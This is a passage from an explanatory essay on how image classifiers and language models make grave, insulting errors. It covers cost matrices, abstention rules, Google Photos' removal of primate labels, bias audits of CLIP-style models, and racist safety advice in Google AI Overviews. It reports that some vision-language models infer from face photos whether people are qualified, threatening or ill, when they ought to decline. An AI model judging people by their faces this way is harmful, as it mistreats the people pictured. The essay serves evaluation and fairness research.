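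Beta(25, 25) is still a poor choice for grave errors. It corrects each prediction in proportion to *w(p)*, which is practically zero when *p* is near 0 or 1. If the network gives a photo of a person a 99.9 percent probability of showing a gorilla, training with this loss does almost nothing to correct the error. Komisarenko reports that the loss kept costs low except when they were extremely unequal, and notes that the costliest situations may be rare in the data, which no choice of loss can fix. Komisarenko also measured only average cost and left risk aversion to future work. For the gorilla label, cross-entropy followed by post-hoc adjustment is a safer starting point.

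### Declining to label

The last part of Russell's remedy is abstention, the option of giving no label. In 1970 C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier should abstain if all mistakes are equally bad. Suppose every mistake costs 1 and leaving a photo unlabelled costs *d*. If the most probable label has probability *p*<sub>max</sub>, posting it has an expected cost of 1 − *p*<sub>max</sub>. The system should therefore abstain when

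$$1 - p_{\max} \ge d, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p_{\max} \le 1 - d$$

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two labels and an abstention cost, *d*, of 0.2. The system posts a label if its probability is above 80 percent and otherwise abstains. It doesn't need an exact probability, since it would post the label at either 88 or 96 percent. One of two labels always has a probability of at least 50 percent, so abstaining is never worthwhile if it costs more than 0.5.

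When costs are unequal, the designer adds a "no label" column to the cost matrix and still chooses the action with the lowest expected cost. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) likewise treats passing a case to a human expert as another action with its own cost. The table applies this method to the two photos from the earlier example and to a third that almost certainly shows a gorilla. Labelling a person "gorilla" costs 1,000, any other mistake costs 1, and no label costs 0.3. The lowest figure in each row is in bold.

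| Probabilities for gorilla, person and dog | "Person" | "Gorilla" | "Dog" | No label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 45%, 5% | 0.55 | 450.05 | 0.95 | **0.30** |
| 96%, 1%, 3% | 0.99 | 10.03 | 0.97 | **0.30** |
| 99.98%, 0.01%, 0.01% | 0.9999 | **0.1001** | 0.9999 | 0.30 |

The system no longer has to label the second photo "dog". Chow's original rule would do worse. With *d* = 0.3, it posts any label with a probability above 70 percent, so it would post "gorilla" on the second photo, at an expected cost of 10.03. Abstaining when unsure protects people from grave errors only if the system requires more certainty for labels that can insult them.

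If the system minimises expected cost and will never learn more about the costs, uncertainty about them gives it no extra reason to abstain, because only the average cost matters. It should treat an insult that costs either 5 or 15 with equal probability the same as one that certainly costs 10. But if someone may answer a question about the costs next week, waiting has an advantage, because the system can add a missing label later but cannot take back an insult. Being able to abstain also makes the answer less valuable. For the earlier photo with a 2 percent chance of a person, the answer was worth 0.70 when the system had to choose a label, but it is worth only 0.09 if the system can leave the photo unlabelled at a cost of 0.3.

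A photo tagger can also harm people by abstaining. A missing label on a picture of a chair is a small nuisance, but a tagger that is less sure about dark-skinned faces will leave more of them unlabelled, and those people will be missing from their families' search results. If it abstained on 20 percent of photos of Black people and 2 percent of photos of white people, it could avoid every insulting label and still treat Black people as harder to recognise as people. A photo tagger would therefore probably need a cost of abstaining that varies from one input to another, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with such a cost.

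Chow's rule also needs accurate probabilities and a known cost of abstaining. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) replaces both with measured error rates and two limits on how often the classifier may abstain. Setting a separate abstention limit for each group would prevent the imbalance in the last example, but an auditor would again need test photos of people who had described themselves.

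### The missing primates

Russell mentions that by early 2018 Google Photos responded to a clear picture of a gorilla and two babies with "Hmm... not seeing this clearly yet". Google had removed the gorilla label, so the response had little to do with how clear the picture was, although it looks like the abstention he recommends.

WIRED tested the app that January with 40,000 images, including many of animals. Searches for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" found nothing, and Google confirmed that it was blocking all four words. "Baboon", "gibbon", "marmoset" and "orangutan" still worked, and the app could find capuchin and colobus monkeys if the user left out the word "monkey". Orangutans are great apes too, which suggests that Google chose the blocked words at least partly because people use them as insults.

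By May 2023, when the New York Times tested several companies' apps with 44 images, Google Photos no longer returned baboons or orangutans either. Lemurs were the only primates it could find. Apple Photos had the same gap, though it found the word "gorilla" in a picture of Gorilla Tape. Amazon's app returned a range of primates for "gorilla", and Microsoft's OneDrive failed to find any animal. Google's image search tool, Lens, did not name a gorilla but displayed photos of other gorillas as visual matches, so the underlying technology could apparently recognise the animal.

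Google told the newspaper that the benefit of these labels "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Apple declined to comment, and its reasons are unknown. *Suggested Searches in Apple Photos*, a 2019 blog post, had already described a search for "gorilla" that found nothing in a collection containing photos of gorillas.

It is unclear whether Google still blocks primates. The app now has a search feature called Ask Photos, which uses Google's Gemini models. It first shows a page of results, which is usually enough for a simple search such as "dog", and Gemini continues working on more complex requests (Google, *Use Ask Photos for photos, information & assistance*). In June, *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature* (Shah, 2026) reported that some users said Ask Photos often struggled to find a picture of a monkey at the zoo. That could be the old block, or the general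 unreliability that users also complained about. In July, Google let people switch to the older search from the results page (Mangalam, 2026, *Google Photos adds a quick toggle between AI and classic search*). Google's *Gemini features in Photos privacy hub* warns of inaccurate or inappropriate answers but lists no blocked words. No one appears to have published a repeat of the newspaper's test with Gemini.

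Google seems to be blocking other words too. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (August 2026) described a user who could not find their own photos by searching for "weed", "cannabis", "marijuana" or "joints", even in the older search. Searching for "hemp" found the pictures, and "beer" and "cigarette" worked normally. Google had not yet replied to the outlet's questions. Android Authority suspects that Gemini's safety filters treat a search of private photos like a chatbot request that might be refused, but this would not explain why the older search also failed. Cannabis searches do not raise the issue of dignity, but the episode suggests that blanket blocking continues and that a synonym can get around it.

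### Removal as an infinite cost

In a cost matrix, removing the gorilla label amounts to this:

| True class | Predicted person | Predicted gorilla | Predicted dog | No label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0 | ∞ | 1 | 0.3 |
| Gorilla | 1 | ∞ | 1 | 0.3 |
| Dog | 1 | ∞ | 0 | 0.3 |

The whole column is infinite, including the entry for a gorilla that the system has correctly identified.

Unlike setting a high error cost, removing a label works even if the network's probabilities are wrong. An overconfident network can still post a label with an error cost of 1,000 or 1,000,000, but it cannot post one that the company has deleted.

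A rough calculation shows why that guarantee might be worth having. Google Photos has trillions of files, according to Shah. Suppose a trillion photos include 500 billion of people and 1 million of gorillas. If a missing label costs 0.3, leaving all the gorillas unlabelled costs 300,000. If labelling a person as a gorilla costs 1,000, then 300 such errors would cancel the benefit of labelling every gorilla. The label is therefore worth keeping only if it appears on fewer than 0.6 in every billion photos of people. To be 95 percent confident of such a rate, a tester would have to check about 5 billion photos of people and find no errors.

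These figures are invented, but real services face the same problem of scale. Margaret Mitchell, who joined Google after the 2015 incident and worked with the Photos team, told The New York Times that an error affecting one person in a billion would still surface in a service of that size. She had supported removing the label "at least for a while". A temporary removal is easier to defend than a permanent one, which keeps the column's costs infinite even though the network's error rate can fall.

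Because Google removed the label, users lost a way to find their zoo pictures, and nobody outside the company can tell whether the network still confuses people with gorillas. The newspaper pointed out that Google never let users judge its efforts to improve the technology. Alciné was dismayed to learn in 2023 that Google had not fully solved the problem, and said that he would never have faith in the technology. Google could keep running the label internally without showing it to users, publish the rate at which it would have appeared on photos of people, and set in advance how low that rate must be before it restores the label.

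Removing one label can also lead the system to choose another insulting one. Suppose the network gives a photo of a person probabilities of 60 percent for "gorilla", 30 percent for "chimpanzee" and 10 percent for "person". If "gorilla" has been deleted and the system posts the next most probable label, it will post "chimpanzee". This may be why Google's list of deleted labels grew to cover nearly all primates. The company can avoid the problem by leaving a photo unlabelled whenever the most probable label is a deleted one.

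Removing a label protects people only from insults that someone has already thought of. In a system with 1,100 labels, deleting one rules out 1,099 of the 1,208,900 possible confusions, or less than a tenth of 1 percent. Removing every primate label would not have prevented the failures below. When WIRED uploaded more than 10,000 images used in facial-recognition research, a search for "African american" returned only a picture of a grazing antelope. AlgorithmWatch's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* also criticised both companies' classifiers after primate labels were blocked. A Google spokesperson replied that an accurate model may learn or even amplify existing biases.

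Russell's remedy has an advantage here, because a designer can be uncertain about a label's cost without knowing what the insult would be. Suppose each unreviewed animal or object label has a 1 percent chance of being a grave insult when applied to a person, with a cost of 1,000, and otherwise has a cost of 1. The average cost is then about 11. If silence has a cost of 0.3, the system could post such a label only when the chance that the image shows a person is below about 3 percent. The threshold would be 30 percent if the designer had assumed an ordinary error. This protection is much weaker than a cost of 1,000 would give, but it covers every label from the first day.

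Asking whether each of the other 1,099 labels could insult a person would take about three hours at ten seconds each. The designer could then use the answers to replace the default, lowering the cost of the harmless labels and raising the cost of the rest. However, the person answering has to recognise the insults. Russell imagined the system asking a Google designer, who might approve a label without knowing that people elsewhere use it as a slur.

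## What accuracy scores miss

A designer who approves a label without recognising it as a slur may still discover the mistake in testing, but only if the mistake affects the score the testers look at. Suppose a company tests two photo taggers on the same million photos. Model A makes 50,000 errors, all ordinary. Model B makes 40,000, of which 20 are grave, such as labelling a person "gorilla". Model A is 95 percent accurate and model B is 96 percent, so if the company chooses by accuracy, it will release B.

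Cost-weighted error is the total cost of the errors rather than their number. If an ordinary error costs 1 and a grave error costs *R*, A's total is 50,000 and B's is 39,980 + 20*R*. The totals are equal when *R* is 501.

| Cost of a grave error | Total for model A | Total for model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 40,000 | B |
| 100 | 50,000 | 41,980 | B |
| 501 | 50,000 | 50,000 | Equal |
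| 1,000 | 50,000 | 59,980 | A |
| 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 20,039,980 | A |

The company can choose without settling the exact cost. Anyone who puts the cost of the insult at 1,000 or at a million would choose A, and only those who put it below 501 would choose B.

### Errors too rare for the test

Many tests use far fewer than a million photos; ImageNet's standard validation set has 50,000. A random sample of that size from the million photos would contain one of B's grave errors on average, and 37 percent of samples would contain none.

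A tester who finds no grave error in 50,000 photos therefore cannot rule such errors out. By the earlier rule of 3*N* clean photos for a rate of one in *N*, the true rate could still be as high as about 60 per million at 95 percent confidence, three times B's actual rate. With *R* at 1,000, grave errors at that rate would count as much as 60,000 ordinary errors per million photos, more than all of A's errors combined.

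Switching from accuracy to cost-weighted error does not solve this problem. On 50,000 photos, A's total would be about 2,500. B's would be about 1,999 if the sample contained no grave error, 2,999 if it contained one and 3,999 if it contained two. B would therefore have the lower total 37 percent of the time, although A is the better model at this cost. Raising *R* to a million would not help, because *R* affects the total only when the sample contains a grave error.

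Choosing the photos carefully helps more. To have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one of B's grave errors, a tester needs about 150,000 photos drawn at random from the whole collection. If half of the million photos show people, 75,000 photos of people are enough, because only those photos can produce the insult. If all 20 errors fall on dark-skinned people in poor light, and such photos make up 2 percent of the collection, about 3,000 of them are enough. ImageNet's validation set is a poor choice for this test because very few of its 1,000 labels describe people.

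### Per-class accuracy, F1 and the ROC curve

Testers often report other scores alongside accuracy. To see whether any of these would reveal the 20 insults, suppose the million photos include 500,000 of people and 1,000 of gorillas. Model B finds 950 of the gorillas and wrongly labels no photos "gorilla" except the 20 of people. The table compares B with an otherwise identical model that labels those 20 people correctly.

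| Score | Model B | Without the 20 insults |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all photos | 96.000% | 96.002% |
| Accuracy on photos of people | 0.004 points lower | – |
| Precision of "gorilla" | 97.9% | 100% |
| F1 for "gorilla" | 0.964 | 0.974 |
| Average F1 over 1,100 labels | About 0.00001 lower | – |
| Area under the ROC curve for "gorilla" | At most 0.00002 lower | – |

Per-class accuracy is the share of photos of one class that get the right label. Twenty errors among 500,000 photos of people barely change it, and they would change it by the same amount if the model had labeled those people as dogs.

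F1 combines precision with recall, the share of real gorillas that the model finds. It changes the most because the gorilla label is rare, so 20 wrong uses are a noticeable share of all its uses. But the score would be the same if the 20 photos had shown chimpanzees. In a wildlife archive with 100,000 gorilla photos, the same 20 insults would lower the label's precision by only 0.02 percentage points. Google chose the labels for its 2013 photo search by their precision, and a label with 97.9 percent precision would probably have seemed safe.

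The ROC curve shows how many gorillas a model finds, and how many other photos it wrongly labels "gorilla", as the designer moves the threshold. The area under it is the chance that a random gorilla photo gets a higher gorilla score than a random photo of something else. Even if the photos of all 20 people scored higher than every gorilla photo, the area would fall by at most about 0.00002, because they are only 20 of the 999,000 photos that don't show gorillas. The area also covers every possible threshold, but the app uses only one.

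The full table of true and predicted labels, called a confusion matrix, contains the number 20 in the cell for people labelled "gorilla". A company could publish that count and the number of photos of people in the test.

### Counting harmful labels directly

Several audits have counted insulting labels directly. In the most detailed protocol, Goyal, Romero-Soriano and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors*, run a classifier on photos of people and sort the labels it produces into categories. For labels from ImageNet, the main categories are these:

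| Category | Labels | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Face, people | Correct |
| Possibly human | Makeup, beard, khimar (a headscarf) | Neither correct nor harmful |
| Non-human | Eighteen labels, including gorilla, ape, monkey, swine, rat and slug | Harmful |
| Crime | Prison | Harmful |

The audit uses two image collections. Casual Conversations supplies 2,982 face images from videos of paid participants in five US cities, usually two per person, one in dark and one in bright lighting. The participants stated their own age and gender, and annotators recorded their skin tone. OpenImages MIAP supplies 43,523 cropped images of people in more varied scenes. The label "dog" counts as harmful only for the face images, since people in everyday photos may be holding a pet.

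For each image, the auditors take the classifier's five most probable labels and discard any below a chosen confidence, usually 10 percent. For each label category, they then report the share of each group's images with at least one remaining label in that category. *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images* (2022) applied this protocol to the face images and published the percentages below.

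| Training method | Label category | Women, darker skin | Women, lighter skin | Men, darker skin | Men, lighter skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, ImageNet | Non-human | 2.3 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| | Human | 37.4 | 18.5 | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| Self-supervised, ImageNet | Non-human | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| | Human | 58.7 | 58.2 | 32.2 | 43.1 |
| Self-supervised, Instagram | Non-human | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
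| | Human | 78.7 | 73.3 | 40.0 | 43.3 |
| Self-supervised, Instagram, larger model | Non-human | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| | Human | 93.0 | 87.3 | 57.2 | 59.8 |

Supervised models learn from labelled images, while self-supervised models first learn from unlabelled ones, here either ImageNet or a billion public Instagram pictures. Before the audit, the researchers trained every model further on the same labelled images so that all could produce labels. The supervised model put an animal label on 2 to 6 percent of the faces in each group, and none of the others exceeded 0.7 percent. Crime labels were rarer, at 1.2 percent or less in every group in the table.

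These percentages are much higher than 20 per million partly because the protocol counts labels that an app might never post. If the classifier gives a photo an 85 percent chance of showing a face and a 12 percent chance of showing a monkey, the photo counts as a harmful case. Wang and colleagues, in their work on image captions, distinguish measurements that readers can take literally from deliberately broad ones that give an upper limit and show where to look for harm. Goyal and colleagues' count is closer to the broad kind, which is useful because it makes rare errors frequent enough to compare in a collection of about 3,000 faces.

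The audit is too small to rule out grave errors. The larger Instagram model put no animal labels on darker-skinned women, but the collection has only 1,329 images of darker-skinned people of any gender. Even if none of those images received a harmful label, the true rate could still exceed 2,000 per million. Only 62 of the images show people over 70, so one harmful label raises the rate for that group by 1.6 percentage points.

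The count also gives every harmful label the same weight. In the supervised model's results, lighter-skinned women received the most animal labels, but the figures do not show how many were "slug" and how many were "gorilla". If an ape label costs 50 times as much on a photo of a Black person, as in the earlier illustration, 2.3 percent could be far worse than 6.0 percent. An auditor would need the counts for each label before applying any costs.

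A company could also get a perfect score by deleting all 18 animal labels, as Google did with several of them. The protocol partly guards against this by also reporting how often people receive a human label. The larger Instagram model almost never applied an animal label, but it labelled only 57.2 percent of darker-skinned men "face" or "people". Many of the rest may have received "beard", which the protocol counts separately. Goyal and colleagues warn that their measures will become unreliable if companies optimise for them.

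The results also depend on the photos. On the more varied OpenImages photos, models trained on Instagram were among the worst for harmful labels, mainly because of animal labels, while the self-supervised model trained on ImageNet remained the best. A designer who tested only on faces could have chosen the wrong model for an app that handles everyday photos.

Goyal and colleagues found that, among supervised models trained on ImageNet, larger networks tended to apply more harmful labels to every group in both collections. They suggest that fitting ImageNet more closely may have undesirable results. However, they tested only one trained copy of each model, so some of the differences could be due to chance, and they did not compare harmful labeling with each model's accuracy.

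### CLIP and the size of the training data

A year earlier, OpenAI had audited its own model CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a piece of text. A user can therefore classify photos with any list of labels without further training. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, and *Evaluating CLIP* (2021) report a test on 10,000 images from FairFace, a collection of face photos. The test used 14 labels that combined a race with a gender, three about crime, such as "thief", and four for non-humans, such as "gorilla".

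CLIP chose a non-human label for 14.4 percent of the images that FairFace classes as Black. For the other six racial categories, the share ranged from 0 to 7.6 percent. When the researchers added "child" to the list of possible labels, CLIP gave far fewer people under 20 a crime or animal label. So the rate of grave errors depended on both the network and the list, and a small change to the list could raise or lower it.

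The same paper reports that a classifier built on CLIP's features was more accurate than a rival model at identifying gender, race and age on FairFace. It cautions that "accuracy on benchmarks offers only one approximation of algorithmic fairness".

Later researchers asked what happens as the training collection grows. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) compared three CLIP models of the same design, each with 428 million adjustable numbers. One came from OpenAI, and the other two were trained on LAION-400M and LAION-2B, public collections of about 400 million and 2 billion captioned web images. The test used 597 portraits from the Chicago Face Database, whose subjects all wore the same grey T-shirt and reported their own race and gender. The labels were "human being" and the seven crime and animal labels from OpenAI's test.

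| Training collection | ImageNet accuracy | Faces labelled "human being" | Black men labelled "criminal" | Black women labelled "criminal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B | 75.4% | 9.4% | 77.4% | 41.3% |
| OpenAI's collection | 75.3% | 13.4% | 20.4% | 22.1% |
| LAION-400M | 73.9% | 18.6% | 14.0% | 21.2% |

The most accurate model did worst on all three measures of harm, and the least accurate did best. This conflict matters even if harmful errors get only a modest extra weight. The LAION-2B model makes about 15 fewer errors per 1,000 ImageNet photos than the LAION-400M model. Suppose one in every 1,000 photos uploaded to an app shows a Black man, and the app labels Black men as criminals at the rates in the table. The LAION-2B model would then make about 0.63 more of these errors per 1,000 photos, so it would be the worse choice if labeling a man a criminal were more than about 24 times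 as bad as an ordinary error.

Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, extended the test to 14 models and found that the effect depended on the size of the network. In the larger networks, moving from 400 million to 2 billion training images raised the probability of the label "criminal" by 65 percentage points for Black men and 69 points for Latino men. In the smaller networks, the same change lowered it by 20 points for Black men and 47 points for Latino men.

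Scores for "gorilla" and the other animal labels were close to zero in all 14 models, and Birhane and colleagues report that these scores fell as the training data grew. A designer who had raised only the cost of the "gorilla" label in the cost matrix would have concluded that more data made the models safer, even though the larger models classified more Black and Latino men as criminals.

Both studies forced each model to choose from eight labels, seven of them insulting. A photo app would offer hundreds of harmless alternatives, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often an app would insult its users. People also rarely caption a portrait "a photo of a human being", which may be why CLIP so seldom chose that label. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that a synonym for "human being" or a different sentence template could easily reverse the results, but reply that they used the standard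 design throughout and still could not avoid the harmful effects. The studies show that a model's accuracy and its record on grave errors can move in opposite directions, but they do not reliably rank the models.

Other tests provide some support. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) describes a comparison in which moving from the smaller LAION collection to the larger one doubled a measure of gender skew in CLIP models and significantly increased racial skew.

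An audit of this kind can find only the insults on its list. *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used a list of 374 words covering crime, occupation, health, religion and other subjects. The researchers ranked FairFace images by how well each matched a word, and found that "terrorist" returned mostly Middle Eastern men. One model, which its developers had adjusted to reduce gender bias, showed more racial bias on some words. Some of the words on the list came from a language model, and the researchers kept about 40 percent of its suggestions. They acknowledge that the list has a Western focus.

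### Audits of newer models

More recent studies cover many more models, although they measure harm less directly. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tests 194 CLIP-style models for reliance on misleading clues. In one test, the models had to judge whether celebrities had blonde hair, which is harder to recognise on men because most blonde people in the photo collection are women. Another test used artificial pictures that placed country vehicles in city scenes and city cars in the country. The score for each test was worst-group accuracy, meaning accuracy on the group the model handled worst.

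More accurate models usually did better on their worst group, but the relationship was much weaker for cars than for hair colour. The rank correlation between ImageNet accuracy and worst-group accuracy, which would be 1 if the two orders matched exactly, was 0.68 for hair colour and 0.27 for cars. Three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83.0 and 85.0 percent scored 31.2, 73.6 and 86.4 percent on the worst group of cars. When models differed only in network size, the larger ones gained 2.6 percentage points on ImageNet on average and lost 4.2 on that group.

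Both tests show how an average can hide a very poor result for a small group, although neither involves insults. If the grave errors also come from unusual combinations, such as dark skin in poor light, a designer should not expect ImageNet accuracy to predict them well.

In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) compared 131 CLIP models on whether their internal representations placed one group closer than another to pleasant words or images. Models that performed better on a set of 35 tasks often showed more bias, with correlations of 0.3 to 0.8. Models trained on data that developers had filtered to improve performance also tended to be more biased.

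However, the strongest of these correlations come from tests that don't involve people, such as whether a model associates flowers more than insects, or musical instruments more than weapons, with pleasant things. A model that has learned more about the world might well make those associations without being more likely to apply insulting labels to people. In the tests on gender, better models associated men more strongly with pleasantness, the opposite of the usual human tendency to favour women. The study gives little reason to think that more accurate models apply more insulting labels.

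In *FairLens*, Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (2026) tested eight models that answer questions about images, giving each more than 100,000 pairs of a face photo and a question about hiring, law or healthcare. Often the photo could not support any answer, so the model should have declined. Instead, models routinely inferred from a face that someone was qualified, threatening or ill, and the weakest model answered 99 percent of the questions it should have declined.

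An ordinary accuracy test would not detect this failure, because every photo in it has a correct label. A comparison between groups would not detect it either if the model judged people in each group by their faces equally often. To count these errors, a designer has to include photos for which the only correct response is to give no label.

None of the three studies measures how often the models liken people to animals, so they don't show whether the error Alciné found has become rarer.

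### When most mistakes are harmless

The main evidence that accuracy is too pessimistic, if anything, comes from Kang and Mussmann, who gave each example its own cost. Besides training with those costs, they used them to score finished classifiers, with a measure called normalized excess cost:

$$\text{normalized excess cost} = \frac{\text{total cost of the misclassified examples}}{\text{total cost of all examples}}$$

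If all examples cost the same, this is just the error rate. To set the costs, Kang and Mussmann often use disagreement between annotators. If *y* people say yes and *n* say no, the cost of a mistake is the size of

$$\log\frac{y+1}{n+1}$$

ignoring any minus sign. When ten annotators agree unanimously, the cost is 2.40. When they split six to four, it is 0.34, and when they split evenly, it is zero. A mistake on a clear case thus costs about seven times as much as a mistake on a six-to-four case.

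| Task and model | Error rate | Normalized excess cost |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments, word frequencies | 5.3% | 1.8% |
| Toxic comments, retrained language model | 4.7% | 1.8% |
| Injured turkeys, retrained image network | 4.8% | 2.3% |
| High blood pressure, decision trees | 21.7% | 14.8% |
| Wild or cultivated plants, retrained image network | 11.1% | 9.3% |

For the blood pressure task, the cost was the distance from the diagnostic threshold, and for the plant task it was a language model's confidence rating. In every task the cost-weighted score was lower than the error rate, because the classifiers made most of their mistakes on borderline examples. The gap was largest for toxic comments, which people often disagree about.

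The new score also ranked methods in nearly the same order as the error rate, with correlations of about 0.95 to 0.98. Its correlation was much weaker with some scores meant to correct for rare classes. On toxic comments, it was 0.41 with balanced accuracy, the average accuracy across classes, and only 0.02 with F2, a version of F1 that gives more weight to recall. A designer who switched from accuracy to one of these scores to better reflect the costs could therefore end up with a score that reflects them less well.

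These results are reassuring about ordinary errors but are little help in judging grave ones. The costs in the study depend on how clear an example is, not on what the wrong label means. Ten annotators would all agree that the photo of Alciné and his friend does not show gorillas, and they would agree just as fully about a clear photo of a sofa, so labelling either photo "gorilla" would carry the same cost of 2.40.

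The formula cannot produce a high enough cost for a grave error either. If all eight billion people on Earth agreed about a photo, the cost of a mistake on it would be only about 68 times that of a mistake on a photo that split ten annotators six to four. With costs in such a narrow range, the ranking unsurprisingly hardly changes. The score also depends on the formula. With a different measure of disagreement, the word-frequency model's score fell from 1.8 to 0.9 percent, although its predictions stayed the same.

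### Why agreement can understate harm

Annotator votes can also hide harm to a minority. Suppose ten people judge whether a comment is toxic, and two of them belong to the group it insults. Everyone recognises open abuse, but a coded insult may be familiar mainly to the people it targets. The table applies Kang and Mussmann's formula to four comments.

| Who calls the comment toxic | Majority label | Cost of a mistake |
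|---|---|---|
| All ten | Toxic | 2.40 |
| Both members of the group and four others | Toxic | 0.34 |
| Both members of the group and three others | None | 0 |
| Both members of the group and one other | Not toxic | 0.69 |

Both members of the targeted group object to all four comments, but the penalty for missing the second is only a seventh of the penalty for missing the first. The third comment does not affect the score. The majority labels the fourth "not toxic", so a classifier is penalized for catching the insult. Averaging people's answers about the cost of an error has a similar effect, but here the majority also determines which answer counts as correct.

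Kang and Mussmann warn that developers could misuse the method to excuse poor performance on examples that are difficult because they affect marginalised groups. They recommend recruiting a diverse pool of annotators, publishing a description of that pool, and checking whether annotators disagree more often on examples about a particular group. A diverse pool would not be enough in the example above, where the group already makes up a fifth of the annotators. The tester would also need to calculate the score from that group's votes alone and see whether it changes.

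Replacing the annotators with a language model does not look promising. Kang and Mussmann compared costs from a language model's confidence ratings with costs from human votes and found correlations of only 0.09 for toxic comments and 0.25 for injured turkeys.

### When the two scores rank models differently

The comparison between models A and B follows a general rule. Let *E* be the total number of errors that each model makes on the same photos and *G* the number that are grave. If B makes fewer errors overall but more grave ones, A is the better model when

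$$R > 1 + \frac{E_A - E_B}{G_B - G_A}$$

If B makes fewer errors than A in total and no more grave errors than A, B ranks above A on both accuracy and cost-weighted error at every value of *R* above 1. The table gives the cost at which the ranking reverses for several pairs of models.

| Extra errors by A, per million photos | Extra grave errors by B, per million photos | *R* at which the ranking reverses |
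|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20 | 501 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,001 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 51 |
| 100 | 1 | 101 |

A conflict is most likely when two models are almost equally accurate. With *R* at 1,000, a lead of one percentage point in accuracy offsets about ten extra grave errors per million photos, and a lead of a tenth of a point offsets only one. Companies often have to choose between models this close, which requires a very large test. To be 95 percent confident that a model makes fewer than two grave errors per million photos, a tester needs to see it make none in about 1.5 million.

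Accuracy understates grave errors for every model and test because it gives each grave error a weight of 1, the same as any other error. The evidence does not show, however, that more accurate models consistently make more grave errors. Ranking models by accuracy clearly conflicts with ranking them by grave errors for the three CLIP models, and may also do so for the larger supervised networks in Goyal and colleagues' audit. But more training data had opposite effects on the label "criminal" in large and small networks, and in Sarridis and colleagues' tests, more accurate models usually performed better on their worst group. No study here compares a large set of models on both accuracy and the number of people their errors insult, so how often the two rankings conflict in practice is unknown.

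## Error costs in models that write free text

A photo tagger chooses from a fixed list of labels, but chatbots and many newer tools that describe pictures write sentences. A language model builds each answer from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10<sup>250</sup> possible answers of 50 tokens, too many to give each its own column in a cost matrix. The designer instead needs a function *c(x, y)* that returns the cost of any answer *y* to any request *x*. In practice, a person following written instructions, or another model that imitates such a person, assigns these costs.

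The expected cost of responding to a request is then

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,c(x,y)$$

where π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model writes *y*. This is not the probability that *y* is true. A model looking at a photo of an old man may divide its probability among "an elderly man", "a weathered face" and thousands of other correct descriptions, each of them individually unlikely.

Many systems also pick tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities. A tagger that always posts the most likely label will never post "gorilla" if it gives that label a probability of 0.1 percent. A language model that gives an insulting answer the same probability will write it about once in 1,000 replies. The designer can have a second model read each draft and reject any it recognises as insulting. If it catches 90 percent of the insults, the rate falls to about one in 10,000.

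### Google's safety advice

In August 2026 users found insults in AI Overviews, the short answers that Google's Gemini model writes from web pages and Google shows above its search results. Tangermann and Christian (2026), in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone*, followed up a Reddit user's discovery by searching for "I'm alone with an African". The answer advised anyone in immediate danger or feeling unsafe to lock the door, move to a safe place and call the emergency services. It added that being alone with another person is a concern only for someone who feels threatened or uncomfortable. Searches about people from many countries, including India, produced similar advice. Drecksler, in *Google says it is fixing AI Overviews*, reports that the advice for a Brit was to offer tea and remark on the weather.

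A week later, Euronews' *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian* (2026) reported that accusations of racial bias had spread through the French media. Saliou's *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans* (2026) extended the experiment and reported racist biases in ChatGPT and Claude as well as Gemini. In *Reflections on Google's AI Overview for "am alone with a muslim" query* (2026), the search researcher Bhaskar Mitra described getting an alarming answer for "muslim" but not for "christian" or "hindu". He noted that other users had reported harmful answers about other religions, and that results almost certainly vary with place, time and user. Because of this variation, a screenshot proves that Google gave an answer but doesn't show how often it does so.

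Nearly every sentence in the answer about an African would be sensible advice to a frightened person. The answer is insulting because the user mentioned only where the other person came from, not a threat, and because the same request about a Brit produces an answer about tea. A judge must see the request to detect the first problem and compare answers about different groups to detect the second. A tester can find both by changing only the group named in the request, running each version many times, and comparing how often the answers contain a warning.

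Google told Futurism, which published Tangermann and Christian's article, that the word "alone" had triggered a safety flag. It also said the results "aren't what they should be" and that it was working on improvements. The word cannot be the whole explanation, because the search about a Brit also contained it. But Drecksler reports that a search about someone from Virginia Beach still produced the warning after the answers about nationalities became neutral. This supports Google's claim that the fault affected more than one kind of group.

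A safety flag that trips easily makes sense if a false alarm costs almost nothing. Suppose we assign a cost of 10,000 to failing to warn someone in real danger and a cost of 1 to an unnecessary warning. By the threshold formula, the system should warn when the chance of danger is above 0.01 percent. If an unnecessary warning also insults a whole nationality, and we raise its cost to 1,000 for that reason, the threshold rises to about 9 percent. A system that writes free text can also ask what is happening and tell every user how to get help, whatever nationality they name.

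The repair may have been incomplete. On 2 October, Life.ru's *С белорусом — отдыхать, с аварцем — искать полицию* ("Relax with a Belarusian, look for the police with an Avar", 2026) reported that AI Overviews were again giving very different advice depending on nationality. Avars are a people from the Caucasus. Life.ru is a state-funded Russian news site, and its report is weaker evidence than the August tests.

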